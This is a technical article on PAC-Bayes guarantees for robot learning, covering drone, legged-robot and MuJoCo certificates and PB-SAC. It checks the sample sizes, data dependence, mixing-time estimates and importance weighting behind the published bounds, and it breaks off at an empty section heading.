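Twenty trials are too few to confirm the guaranteed success rate of 88.6%, even though the observed rate, 90%, is close to it. The drone would succeed 18 or more times in 2.5% of such tests if its true success rate were 68.3%, and 18 or fewer times in 2.5% of them if it were 98.8%. The exact 95% interval therefore runs from about 68% to 99%, which includes rates far below the guarantee and far above it.

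Even 20 successes in 20 trials would not have confirmed the guarantee, because the lower bound on the success rate would be 86.1% at 95% confidence, still short of 88.6%. Confirming it at that confidence level would take 25 trials without a failure. A drone that succeeds exactly 88.6% of the time has six or more failures in 20 trials only about 2% of the time, so six failures would have been fair evidence against the guarantee, while fewer would have left the question open.

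The guarantee also covers only further draws from the simulator, whereas the flights took place among real obstacles. The Swing has no obstacle sensor, so motion-capture cameras tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer on the ground used this data to simulate a depth sensor's readings. The trials therefore tested the model of the drone's motion but not the effect of a real sensor's errors.

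### Sim-to-Lab-to-Real

Later systems used richer sensing. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives*, Veer and Majumdar (2020) trained a simulated drone to choose among prepared manoeuvres based on what it sees. Using 4,000 obstacle courses, they guaranteed with 99% confidence that the drone would get through at least 78.45% of new courses on average.

*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) extends the approach to a four-legged robot that crosses furnished rooms with a colour camera and no map. In the "Sim" stage of training, the robot practises in 500 simulated rooms with randomly placed furniture, and the result becomes the prior. In the "Lab" stage, it practises in another 1,000 simulated rooms, this time with realistic layouts, and these produce the posterior and the bound. Because the prior comes from different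 rooms, it can be very well informed and still be independent of the data in the bound, as the theorem requires.

A network that processes camera images has many weights, and a distribution over all of them could easily make the KL divergence enormous. Hsu and colleagues avoid this by freezing the weights after the Sim stage and feeding the network a short vector of random numbers along with the image (20 numbers in their simpler test rooms). Different vectors make the robot take different routes around the furniture, and the Lab stage changes only the distribution of the vectors. The KL divergence is then between two Gaussians over this short vector.

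They also add a *shield*. A backup policy learns to predict how close the robot will come to an obstacle if the robot takes the proposed action and then keeps as far from obstacles as it can. When the predicted distance is too small, the backup policy takes over. The table compares the shielded robot with one trained by the earlier PAC-Bayes Control method without a shield. A run is safe if the robot hits nothing, and successful if it also reaches its target.

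| | Guaranteed | New simulated rooms | Real rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, with shield | 70.1% | 78.6% | 76.7% (23 of 30) |
| Safety, with shield | 70.8% | 79.4% | 86.7% (26 of 30) |
| Success, without shield | 29.7% | 36.6% | 43.3% (13 of 30) |

The paper's table reports these figures correctly, but its running text gives 0.366 and 0.786 as the success bounds without and with the shield. Those two numbers are the success rates in new simulated rooms.

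The shield raises the guaranteed success rate by 40 points, mostly by improving the robot's performance. The gap hardly changes, from 6.9 points without the shield to 8.5 with it. Improving the policy is often the most direct way to improve the bound. Even so, the safety guarantee allows collisions in up to 29.2% of runs. That is too many for households with children, which Hsu and colleagues give as an example of where robots need a certificate.

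Using more Lab rooms narrows the gap, as using more environments did for the vehicle. In a version with densely packed furniture, the gap for success was 17.5 points with 100 rooms, 8.5 with 500 and 8.0 with 1,000. Hsu and colleagues conclude that getting the gap below ten points takes at least a few hundred environments. They could not provide that many physically, so their "Lab" is a simulator.

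Hsu and colleagues describe the real-room results as validating the guarantees, and they add that earlier hardware tests of PAC-Bayes Control consistently did the same. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Even if the 30 runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 58% to 90% for the success rate and about 69% to 96% for safety, and both intervals extend below the corresponding guarantee. The runs weren't independent, because the robot made three in each of ten rooms. All three runs that ended without a collision or an arrival took place in the same room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from a cluster of desks. For a claim about new rooms, the sample size is closer to ten than to 30. Hsu and colleagues also picked the ten rooms for their similarity to the simulated ones, so the results provide little evidence about rooms in general.

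### Successors in 2025 and 2026

A 2026 review, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*, cites robot-learning applications of PAC-Bayes bounds from 2021 to 2023. More recent work has developed the idea in several ways, and some of it no longer produces a certificate.

*PAC-DP* (Yeganegi, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses the PAC-Bayes formula to train *diffusion policies*, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a sequence of robot actions remains. The paper applies the formula to the error in predicting the noise, not to the robot's failure rate. It also multiplies the KL divergence by a factor between one in a million and one in 10,000, so the quantity it minimises is no longer a valid bound. On most of the tasks, factors above one in 100,000 made the policies worse because the penalty held the posterior too close to the prior. This suggests that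 a bound with the full KL divergence would be very loose. The paper reports no numerical guarantee.

It often works as a training method. On a difficult task that requires assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, the success rate rose from 40% to 74%. But on a task that involves passing an object between two arms, the success rate dropped from 76% to 70% although the noise-prediction error fell by almost two thirds. Even a tight bound on the prediction error would not have revealed this drop.

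Yeganegi and colleagues also report 200 successes in 200 executions on a real arm. They generated five motions for each of four tasks and replayed each motion ten times without sensor feedback. The replays mainly show that the arm repeats a motion reliably. Twenty distinct motions without a failure limit the failure rate to 13.9% at 95% confidence, whereas 200 independent runs would limit it to 1.5%.

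Work in control theory has aimed to relax the conditions of the original theorem. One condition is that the cost lies between 0 and 1, but engineers usually measure a controller by a quadratic cost, which grows with the square of the error and has no maximum. Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, derives bounds for such costs when the system is linear and the disturbances are Gaussian. The result also covers a single controller, the average of the posterior, so the installed controller doesn't have to be drawn at random. The experiments so far concern a double integrator, in effect a mass that a force pushes along a line. *PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2025) still uses a randomly drawn neural controller, but restricts its architecture so that every controller in the posterior keeps the system stable.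 Its bound on cost still holds only on average.

None of these results resolves the gap between simulator and hardware that remained after the drone flights. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) addresses it in testing, by combining measurements on physical robots with simulator runs to certify a finished policy. Its certificates were on average about 52% narrower than those of nine other methods. One of the tests measured how accurately a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, follows commands for speed and turning. No matching simulator was available for the humanoid data, so the method used synthetic ones.

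## Certificates for simulated walking robots from 100 evaluation episodes

Evaluation runs can also support a guarantee about how accurately a model predicts a policy's returns. Tasdighi and colleagues compute such guarantees, which they call risk certificates, for simulated robots that learn to walk. The robots, which include the four-legged Ant and the one-legged Hopper, come from MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator. Tasdighi and colleagues need only 100 episodes to compute each certificate, and they consider the results tight enough for practical use.

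Their method has four steps:

1. Train a policy with an *actor-critic* algorithm, in which one network picks the actions and another estimates the reward that will follow. Then freeze the policy.
2. Run the frozen policy for 100 episodes and record the return from each step onwards.
3. Fit a *Bayesian neural network*, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each, to predict these returns.
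4. Compute a PAC-Bayes bound on the network's expected squared error.

### The bounded quantity

The certificate limits

L(P) = average of (predicted return − actual return)²

over new data and over networks drawn from the posterior P. This is the error of the return predictor. It is not the robot's chance of falling, and a low value doesn't mean that the robot walks well. A robot that topples over immediately in every episode collects almost the same small return each time, so a network can predict its returns very accurately and earn an excellent certificate.

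Returns are normalised in these results, so a bound of 0.073 limits the typical (root-mean-square) prediction error to √0.073, or about 0.27, on the normalised scale. The average return is also within 0.27 of the network's average prediction, because the square of an average error can't exceed the average squared error. To guarantee performance from this, a user would still have to establish the average prediction on new data and convert normalised returns back into rewards.

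The same 100 episodes can bound the chance of falling more directly. Training did not use them, so a held-out bound applies without any predictor. If the robot never falls in 100 independent episodes, the exact binomial upper bound on its chance of falling in an episode is 3.3% at 96.5% confidence, the level Tasdighi and colleagues use.

The predictor adds a forecast for the robot's current situation, which an operator could use to notice that an episode is likely to go badly. The certificate bounds the average error of these forecasts, but they could still be inaccurate just before a fall, since falls may be too rare to affect the average much.

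### How recursion reuses the data

The policy was not trained on the 100 episodes, but the predictor was. The predictor therefore needs a bound that holds on training data, and the KL divergence between its posterior and prior can be large if the prior contains no information about the robot. A common remedy is to learn the prior from half of the episodes and compute the bound on the other half. This brings the prior closer to the posterior but reduces N from 100 to 50.

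Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, point out another drawback of this remedy. The final bound doesn't account for how much data went into the prior, so a prior learned from three episodes counts the same as one learned from 50. Repeating the process, with each posterior becoming the next prior, doesn't help, because only the last batch of data appears in the final bound.

Their solution splits the error of the current posterior, Pₜ, into two parts:

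L(Pₜ) = [ L(Pₜ) − κ L(Pₜ₋₁) ] + κ L(Pₜ₋₁)

Here Pₜ₋₁ is the previous posterior, now used as the prior, and κ is a number between 0 and 1. Wu and colleagues and Tasdighi and colleagues both use κ = 1/2. The bracket is then the *excess loss*, the new predictor's error minus half the old one's, and the last term is half the old predictor's error. The same formula can split the old predictor's error again, and so on back to the first predictor, whose error can be bounded with an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound.

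The saving comes from a rule that each step may fit its posterior to its own portion of the data and all earlier ones, while computing its bound from its own portion and all later ones. Tasdighi and colleagues divide their 100 episodes into portions of 3, 4, 6, 12, 25 and 50, which gives the following counts.

| Step | Episodes available for learning | Episodes used in the bound | Weight in the final bound |
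|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 100 | 1/32 |
| 2 | 7 | 97 | 1/16 |
| 3 | 13 | 93 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 25 | 87 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 50 | 75 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 100 | 50 | 1 |

The first predictor learns from only three episodes and is probably poor, but its bound uses all 100. This is valid because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior at once, including one fitted to a small part of the data. The first bound is halved five times before it enters the final bound, so even a very loose one adds little.

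Excess loss also tends to vary less than plain loss, which makes it easier to bound. Suppose two classifiers err on the same 10% of images. The plain loss is 1 on those images and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is 0.09. The excess loss is 1/2 on those images and 0 elsewhere, so its variance is 0.0225. If the two classifiers err on entirely different images, however, the variance of the excess loss is 0.1225, which is higher than that of the plain loss. The method therefore works best when consecutive predictors err on the same cases.

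The bound on the excess loss has to use the smaller variance. The lecture notes *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describe the PAC-Bayes-kl bound as "blind" to variance, so using it here would lose the benefit. For classifiers, the excess loss with κ = 1/2 can only be −1/2, 0, 1/2 or 1, so Wu and colleagues bound how often it reaches each of the three higher values and add up the results.

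They tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, using 60,000 for training. Over eight steps, the bound on the error rate fell from 61.2% to 15.8%, and the final classifier misclassified 9.7% of the test images. The best non-recursive method, which also used excess loss, had a bound of 19.2%. Two-step recursion had a looser bound of 32.1% because half of the first predictor's loose bound remained in the total.

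### Results for 75 policies

Tasdighi and colleagues trained policies for five robots at three skill levels, from novice to expert, with five random seeds for each combination. They computed four bounds for each of the 75 policies: an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound, one with a prior learned from part of the data, and two recursive bounds, one of them with six steps. The failure probability was 0.025 for the PAC-Bayes bound plus 0.01 for the error from estimating posterior averages with a finite number of sampled networks, so the confidence level is 96.5% if all the assumptions hold.

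That confidence level applies to each bound separately. Quoting the lowest of the four requires a correction, just as choosing the best of several policies does. Without the correction, only 86% confidence is guaranteed.

For the expert Ant with seed 1, the squared error on test data was 0.040, and six-step recursion lowered the bound from 0.101 to 0.073. The remaining gap of 0.033 between the bound and the test error is small for a PAC-Bayes bound. The non-recursive bound with a learned prior was lower still, at 0.057, and it beat six-step recursion for 20 of the 25 expert policies. Recursion, which Tasdighi and colleagues present as central to their approach, is therefore not the main reason the expert certificates are tight. A prior learned from the same robot's episodes seems to matter more.

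Recursion made the bound much looser for the novice Hopper with seed 4. The test error was 0.155, the two non-recursive bounds were 1.011 and 1.324, and the six-step recursive bound was 2.850. The weights in the table above add up to almost 2, so the six terms had a weighted average of about 1.45. If the predictor had stopped improving, with an error of 0.155 at each step, its true excess loss would have been about 0.08. In that case, nearly all of the bound was an allowance for uncertainty, which each step added again. Recursion shrinks the uncertainty inherited from early steps, but it can't help if the later steps are just as uncertain.

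Tasdighi and colleagues also report the correlation between the bounds and the test errors. At the higher skill levels it was above 0.9 for almost all robots, while for the Hopper it was between 0.4 and 0.65. A high correlation makes the bounds useful for ranking predictors but doesn't show that the bounds are valid.

### What counts as a data point

The certificates' validity depends on N, the number of independent data points. The paper doesn't give a value for N, but it appears to count individual steps rather than episodes, pairing each step with the return from that step onwards. Tasdighi and colleagues recognise that neighbouring steps are too similar to count separately, so they *thin* the data, keeping only every third or fifth step, and treat the remaining steps as independent.

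If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, keeping every fifth leaves 200, so 100 such episodes would provide 20,000 data points. These are far from independent, because their returns are made up of largely the same rewards. The return from step t is

Gₜ = (rewards of the next five steps, discounted) + γ⁵ Gₜ₊₅

With γ = 0.99 and retained steps five apart, the return at each retained step includes 95% of the return at the next one (γ⁵ ≈ 0.951). The steps would have to be about 300 apart for this share to fall below 5%, which would leave only three or four per episode. Even those would all be affected by anything unusual about that run, such as an awkward start. Zitouni and colleagues therefore argue that bounds for independent data can't be applied directly to the steps of a trajectory.

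A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If each of n episodes contributes m steps, and the errors at any two steps of the same episode have correlation r, then the average over all the steps is about as precise as an average over

N_eff = nm / ( 1 + (m − 1) r )

independent points. For 100 episodes of 200 retained steps, a correlation of 0.1 reduces the 20,000 points to an effective 957, and a correlation of 0.5 reduces them to 199. Real correlations fade with distance along the episode, so the formula is only a rough guide, and putting N_eff into the PAC-Bayes theorem wouldn't make the result a proved bound. It does show that a modest correlation, which thinning could easily leave behind, can remove most of the apparent evidence.

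The cautious choice is to count whole episodes, as PAC-Bayes Control does, using the average squared error of each. This gives N = 100.

The bound also depends on the largest possible squared error, M, which the paper doesn't report either. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound needs losses between 0 and 1, so a user divides the loss by M, computes the bound and multiplies the result by M. A bound computed this way can't exceed M, so M must be above 1 on the normalised scale for the novice Hopper, whose non-recursive bounds exceeded 1. Those bounds are close to vacuous unless M is much larger than they are, which a reader can't check without knowing M.

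The next table shows how much the PAC-Bayes-kl bound depends on N and M. It assumes an observed squared error of 0.04 (as for the expert Ant), δ = 0.025 and a KL divergence of zero, which is the most favourable case.

| Largest possible squared error | 100 independent episodes | 20,000 independent steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.074 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.153 | 0.046 |
| 2 | 0.234 | 0.049 |

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and only the episodes are independent, the bound is about 0.15, twice the reported 0.073. Even if the predictor had been fixed before anyone saw the episodes, the Chernoff bound would be 0.116. A formula that takes advantage of small variance could give a tighter bound if the squared error hardly differed between episodes, but nobody can assume that in advance. Reaching 0.073 with the PAC-Bayes-kl formula would take about 810 independent points, and more once the KL divergence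 is above zero.

Six-step recursion would need even more data, because its last step uses only the final 50 episodes. In Wu and colleagues' version for classifiers, a last step with 50 independent points and δ = 0.025 adds at least 0.17 to the bound, even if the last two predictors make no errors. With the 30,000 images in the last step of their own experiment, this minimum is about 0.0004. Their theorem assumes an independent sample, so successive steps of a walk can't be counted as separate points, as separate images plausibly can.

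The expert Ant's certificate could still be correct. The first row of the table shows that 100 independent episodes would be enough for a value near 0.073 if the squared error could never exceed 0.2 and the KL divergence were negligible. But the paper doesn't establish that limit on the error. The agreement between bound and test error can't replace it, because an invalid formula can also produce values slightly above the test error. Until someone recomputes the certificates with whole episodes as data points, or with a proved correction for the dependence between steps, the published values are better read as estimates of the predictor's error than as guarantees at 96.5% confidence.

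## A bound computed during training: PAC-Bayes Soft Actor-Critic

Tasdighi and colleagues had no proved correction for the dependence between successive steps of a walk. Zitouni and colleagues derive one and compute the resulting bound every 20,000 steps while the policy is learning. Their algorithm, PAC-Bayes Soft Actor-Critic (PB-SAC), also uses the bound to guide training. Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning were far too loose for this, mainly because they bounded the return indirectly.

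### The first PAC-Bayes bounds for reinforcement learning

Fard and Pineau (2010), in *PAC-Bayesian Model Selection for Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first such bounds for learning from a fixed batch of recorded steps. These bounds covered problems with a finite number of states. Fard, Pineau and Szepesvári (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to continuous states, such as the position and speed of a car.

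The 2012 bound limits how far an estimated *value function* can be from the true one. A value function gives the expected discounted return starting from each state. We cannot observe the true function, so the method checks whether the estimate is self-consistent. The value of a state should equal the expected next reward plus γ times the value of the next state, and the *Bellman error* is the difference between the two.

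A small Bellman error can hide a large error in value. Suppose an estimate is too high by 1 in every state. One side of the equation is then too high by 1 and the other by γ, so the mismatch is only 1 − γ, or 0.01 when γ = 0.99. To get back from the Bellman error to the error in value, the proof has to divide by 1 − γ. Fard and colleagues work with squared errors, so their bound has the form

squared value error ≤ [ observed squared Bellman error + penalty − noise ] / (1 − γ)²

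Each term is an average over value functions from the posterior. The noise term, which the user has to know or estimate separately, removes the observed error caused by random rewards and next states. The penalty contains the KL divergence and shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of recorded steps. Because the penalty is divided by (1 − γ)², n has to grow as (1 − γ)⁻⁴ to keep the result from growing. With everything else fixed, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 therefore takes 10,000 times as much data.

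The two bounds from 2010 have the same problem. One of Fard and Pineau's test cases is a chain of ten states with three actions in each. Only the last state gives a reward, which is 1, and γ is 0.9, so no value can exceed 10. With 20 samples of every action in every state, δ = 0.05 and a KL divergence of zero, their theorem limits the error in value to about 114. The limit rules nothing out until it falls below 10, which would take about 3,300 samples of each action in each state, or roughly 100,000 in total.

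Both papers nevertheless used the bounds to decide how far to trust prior knowledge. In one experiment, Fard and Pineau learned a value function on a small grid with puddles and used it as the prior on a new map. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the weight of the prior, where 0 leaves it out and 1 gives the usual Bayesian mixture of prior and data. The algorithm picks the λ with the lowest bound. Fard and colleagues did the same for a car that has to climb a hill and for a simulation, based on rat brain tissue, of electrical stimulation to treat epileptic seizures. In the table, the puddle rows give regret, which is the shortfall from the best possible return, and the other rows give the squared error in value. Lower is better for both.

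| Test | Data only (λ = 0) | Full prior (λ = 1) | λ chosen by the bound | Average λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddles, similar map | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Puddles, different map | 0.19 | 1.16 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Car, stronger engine | 2.35 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1 |
| Car, different reward | 0.03 | 2.38 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Seizures, similar stimulation | 0.0044 | 0.0013 | 0.0022 | 0.62 |
| Seizures, no stimulation | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

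On the puddle and car tests, selection with the bound mostly worked well, using a helpful prior and ignoring a misleading one. On the noisier seizure tests, it ended up between the two extremes both times.

A very loose bound can still be used to choose λ, because the choice requires only a ranking. A term that is the same for every λ doesn't affect the ranking, however large it is. The relative size of the KL penalty does affect it, and Fard and Pineau replaced some of the proved constants with more optimistic ones before minimising the bound. The numbers they minimised were therefore useful scores but not guarantees. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives model selection as the main use of these bounds and notes that the work had so far produced few empirical results.

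### From one changed step to a bound on the return

Zitouni and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, avoid the Bellman error altogether. They bound the policy's expected discounted return directly. Suppose a policy runs for T episodes of H steps each, with every reward between 0 and R_max. The proof starts by asking how much a single step can matter. If someone altered the reward at step h of one episode and left everything else alone, the average return over the T episodes would change by at most

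c_h = γ^(h−1) R_max / T

This is the *bounded-differences* property. Early steps matter more than late ones because of the discounting, and the squares of all these limits add up to

‖c‖² = R_max² (1 − γ^(2H)) / ( T (1 − γ²) )

If the steps were independent, a standard result called McDiarmid's inequality would turn ‖c‖² into a limit on how far the observed average is likely to stray from its mean. The steps of a walk are not independent, but they do form a *Markov chain*, a process whose next state depends on the past only through the present state. Paulin (2018) extended McDiarmid's inequality to such chains. In this version, the chance that the average strays by t or more is at most

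2 exp( −2t² / (‖c‖² τ_min) )

The new factor, τ_min, accounts for memory. To define it, start the chain from two different states and compare the probabilities of where it will be t steps later. The *mixing time* τ(ε) is the smallest t at which the two sets of probabilities differ by at most ε for every possible event, whichever two states one started from. Paulin's parameter is then

τ_min = the smallest value, over all ε from 0 up to but not including 1, of τ(ε) × ( (2 − ε) / (1 − ε) )²

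A smaller ε gives a longer mixing time and a smaller multiplier. The parameter τ_min depends on both, so it is not itself a number of steps. If a chain needs 100 steps to mix to within ε = 1/4, the multiplier is about 5.4 and τ_min could be as high as 544. Fard and colleagues had already used a related quantity, the *forgetting time*. They divided the number of recorded steps by it to get an effective sample size.

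So far the argument covers one fixed policy. The last part extends it to a posterior chosen after seeing the data. Let Δ be the difference between a policy's observed and expected return. Paulin's result implies that, for a fixed policy, exp(Δ² / (‖c‖² τ_min)) is at most √2 on average over draws of the data. Because the designer fixes the prior before seeing the data, the same limit holds for the average over policies from the prior. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds √2/δ with probability at most δ. A general inequality, the *change of measure*, then carries the result over to the posterior:

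average of f under P ≤ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln( average of exp(f) under P₀ )

Putting f = Δ² / (‖c‖² τ_min) and taking the square root gives the theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

expected return ≥ observed return − √( ‖c‖² τ_min [ KL(P ‖ P₀) + ln(√2/δ) ] )

Both returns are averages over policies from the posterior. For a given penalty and τ_min, moving from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.99 multiplies the data requirement by about 9.5, compared with 10,000 under the older bounds. This comparison slightly favours the new bound, because the older ones limit the error of a value function across states and not just the average return. However, the average return is more useful for a guarantee about a policy.

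### How PB-SAC trains a policy

PB-SAC builds on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an actor-critic algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random. PB-SAC adds a Gaussian posterior over the policy network's weights. The actor, which is the network in use, always has the posterior's average weights. Training mostly proceeds as in SAC. To explore, the algorithm often draws several policies from the posterior and takes the action that the critic rates highest.

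Every 20,000 training steps, a bound cycle begins:

1. Run the current actor for 100 fresh episodes of 500 steps and estimate the mixing parameter from them.
2. Split the episodes into two parts. Use the first to adjust the posterior so that the bound improves.
3. Compute the bound on the second part, with δ = 0.1.
4. Load the new average weights into the actor. Freeze it for a while and retrain the critic on many policies from the posterior, because the critic's old estimates no longer fit.

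From time to time, the algorithm also moves the prior most of the way towards the current posterior, which keeps the KL divergence from growing very large. This is valid as long as the prior stays fixed while the algorithm collects the episodes for the next certificate.

Zitouni and colleagues tested PB-SAC on four simulated MuJoCo robots (HalfCheetah, Ant, Hopper and Walker2d) and the bound did not noticeably hurt learning. PB-SAC's returns matched or slightly exceeded SAC's on HalfCheetah and Ant, and both algorithms did well on the other two. On a version of Ant with very delayed rewards, PB-SAC beat SAC and eventually overtook PBAC, which Tasdighi and colleagues had designed for exploration in such tasks.

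Computing the bounds did take a lot of simulation. A run of a million training steps has 50 bound cycles, each using 50,000 steps of fresh episodes. That adds 2.5 million steps, which must be separate from the million training steps. In a simulator they take only computing time, but on a physical robot, certification would require running the robot for two and a half times as many steps as training.

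On HalfCheetah, the certificates became informative within the first 100,000 steps and rose as the policy improved. Zitouni and colleagues report that the bounds widened when performance fluctuated and tightened when it settled, which they take as a sign that the certificates track real uncertainty. However, the formula for the bound doesn't include the variance of the returns. The number of episodes and the discount factor stay the same during training, and the algorithm never revises its mixing estimate downwards. The penalty can therefore shrink only when the KL divergence falls, and that divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior, not how erratically the robot behaves.

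### The size of the penalty

With γ = 0.99, 100 episodes of 500 steps and δ = 0.1, ‖c‖² is about 0.50 R_max², where R_max is the maximum reward, and ln(√2/δ) is 2.65. If the KL divergence is zero, the penalty is about 1.15 √τ_min R_max. The highest possible discounted return over 500 steps is about 99 R_max.

| Method | Penalty, in multiples of R_max |
|---|---|
| Mixing parameter 1 | 1.2 |
| Mixing parameter 4 | 2.3 |
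| Mixing parameter 100 | 11.5 |
| Mixing parameter 1,000 | 36.5 |
| Hoeffding's bound on the 100 returns, one fixed policy | 10.7 |
| PAC-Bayes bound on the 100 returns, KL divergence zero | 16.2 |

If the observed return is 80, the theorem guarantees at least 68.5 with a mixing parameter of 100 and 43.5 with 1,000. Neither bound is vacuous, but with a parameter of 1,000, any policy with an observed return below about 37% of the maximum gets a negative bound, which is vacuous when rewards are never negative.

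The last two rows of the table treat each episode as one data point, as PAC-Bayes Control does, and need no mixing time. Hoeffding's bound is tighter than the new theorem's unless τ_min is below about 85. Since the multiplier in the definition is at least 4, this requires a robot whose state hardly depends on its starting state after 21 steps. The PAC-Bayes bound for whole episodes is the fairer comparison for a posterior. The new theorem's bound is tighter than that one for τ_min up to about 196 when the KL divergence is zero, and this threshold falls towards 98 as the KL divergence grows.

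The theorem is meant for long runs without resets, where there may be only one episode to count. PB-SAC collects 100 separate episodes, so it could have used the simpler bound.

The certificate is also narrower than it may sound. With γ = 0.99, everything after step 300 contributes less than 5% of the maximum return, so a robot that always fell at step 300 could still have an excellent certified return. The paper's list of settings omits R_max, which a reader needs to convert a certificate into rewards.

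### How quickly a robot forgets

The largest uncertainty in the penalty comes from τ_min, which is unknown for these robots. PB-SAC estimates it from the *autocorrelation* of the rewards, which measures how strongly the reward at one step predicts the reward some steps later. The algorithm treats the process as mixed once this correlation is close to zero.

Autocorrelation can underestimate the theorem's mixing time, which is defined by comparing every pair of starting states, including ones the robot rarely visits. For example, a robot may occasionally land on its back and be unable to get up. Its future then differs from that of an upright robot until the episode ends. If none of the 100 episodes includes such a fall, the rewards reflect only normal walking, and the estimate may be a few dozen steps when the true mixing time is in the hundreds.

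Zitouni and colleagues acknowledge that an estimate that is too low makes the bound overconfident, so they err on the high side. They start from a conservative value, check the autocorrelation of state features as well as rewards, and keep the largest estimate so far. This makes a serious underestimate less likely but can't exclude one, since all the signals come from the same episodes. The stated 90% confidence also doesn't account for errors in the estimate.

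Zitouni and colleagues also ran PB-SAC on HalfCheetah with the mixing parameter fixed at values from 1 to 1,000. Higher values gave looser certificates, as the formula requires, but the certificates stayed informative even at 1,000. They conclude that overestimating the parameter does less harm than they had expected. This suggests that a user can set it cautiously high. The experiment doesn't show which value is correct, though, and a certificate computed with 1 would look just as good if the true parameter were 500.

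Some of the tested values of τ_min are impossible under the paper's own definition. The multiplier ((2 − ε)/(1 − ε))² is at least 4, its value at ε = 0, and mixing takes at least one step, so τ_min can't be below 4 even if all the steps are independent. A footnote partly explains this by linking a value of 1 to the original McDiarmid inequality for independent data, not to the inequality in the proof. The certificates for a value of 1 therefore show how tight a bound for independent data would be, but they aren't valid for a walking robot.

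A value of 1,000 may not be an overestimate, since it allows at most 250 steps for complete mixing, or about 184 for mixing to within 1/4. The resets provide a safe upper limit. If every episode lasts 500 steps and begins from a fresh random start, then after 500 steps the robot is in a new episode and its state no longer depends on the earlier one. The parameter therefore can't exceed 4 × 500 = 2,000. Using this value would remove the need for any estimate, but the penalty would be 51.6 times the maximum reward, almost five times Hoeffding's.

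### Weights for episodes from another policy

The derivation above assumed that the policy under evaluation had produced the episodes. In PB-SAC, the actor produces them, while the bound concerns policies drawn from the posterior. The algorithm therefore has to weight the episodes, as with old recordings. Each *importance weight* is a product of 500 probability ratios, one per step. If the drawn policy is 1% more likely than the actor to take each action, the weight is about 145.

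Zitouni and colleagues assume that rewards remain between 0 and R_max after weighting, and they point to the standard practice of capping large weights. They confirm in their appendix that capping is conservative when returns are never negative. HalfCheetah's rewards can be negative, for example when it runs backwards, so even capping needs an adjustment there.

A more serious problem is that weighting can violate the bounded-differences property. Without weights, changing the last of 500 steps can alter an episode's return by at most 0.0066 times the maximum reward, R_max. But if an episode has a weight of 1 and earns R_max at every step, replacing its final action with one that the drawn policy would never take reduces the weight to zero. This removes the episode's entire return of 99 R_max from the sum, a change about 15,000 times the limit used in the proof for that step. All the weighted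 rewards are between 0 and R_max before and after the change, so the proof's assumption that they stay in this range does not guarantee bounded differences.

The appendix addresses a related worry, that changing one step will affect the rest of the episode. It counts the effects on all later steps and finds that the constants are large enough. But the weight also multiplies the earlier rewards, which the argument does not cover. One fix would be to treat each weighted episode as a single data point with a known maximum return, which would also make the mixing time unnecessary.

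The PB-SAC implementation treats the weights differently again. It takes the logarithm of each weight, standardises the logarithms to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and converts them into positive shares that add up to 1. A small example suggests that this can greatly overestimate the return, although Zitouni and colleagues state that it has the same conservative effect as capping because every share lies between 0 and 1. Suppose half of the actor's episodes return 100 and half return 0, and the drawn policy makes the good episodes much rarer, so that their true weight is 0.01 and that of the bad ones is 1.99. The drawn policy's expected return is then 0.5. After standardisation, the logarithms become −1 and +1, whatever their original size. The good episodes get about 12% of the total share, so the weighted average return is about 12, or 24 times the true value. Capping could not produce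 such an overestimate on average.

How often such errors occur in PB-SAC depends on how much the drawn policies differ from the actor. The posterior starts out narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for each network weight, so the error may often be small, but that is not enough for a guarantee.

### A simpler certificate from the same episodes

In the pseudocode, PB-SAC adjusts the posterior on one part of the episodes and computes the bound on the other. The second part had no influence on the posterior, so it is held-out data, and the KL term is unnecessary. The finished posterior can serve as its own prior for the second part, because it was complete before those episodes entered the calculation, and the KL divergence is then zero. The bound is still valid with the KL term, but it is looser than it needs to be.

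Splitting the episodes also loosens the bound. If half go to each part, the bound is computed from 50 episodes instead of 100, and the penalties rise by a factor of √2, to 16.3 with a mixing parameter of 100 and 51.6 with 1,000. The pseudocode both splits the episodes and keeps the KL term. A user could instead use all 100 episodes for both purposes and keep the KL term, as PAC-Bayes allows, or keep the split and drop the KL term, as held-out data allows.

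The simplest certificate uses the plain average return of the 100 episodes, without the posterior or the weights. The episodes all come from the current actor, which was fixed before they began. If they are independent and the limits on the rewards are correct, their average return minus 10.7 times the maximum reward is a lower bound on that actor's expected return with 90% confidence. PB-SAC changes the actor at the end of each bound cycle, so certifying the updated actor would require running the episodes after the update. The result would apply to the network that a user would install, whereas the PAC-Bayes certificate covers an average over random draws from the posterior.

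The bound can still be useful as a training objective, where it only has to move the posterior in a good direction, much as the early bounds only had to rank values of λ. But Zitouni and colleagues want to use it for more than training. Their summary for general readers describes "trustworthy, real-time confidence certificates" and mentions healthcare and autonomous systems. Such certificates require the theorem's conditions to hold, and a held-out test after training is easier to defend than a bound computed during it.

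### Fifty certificates in one run

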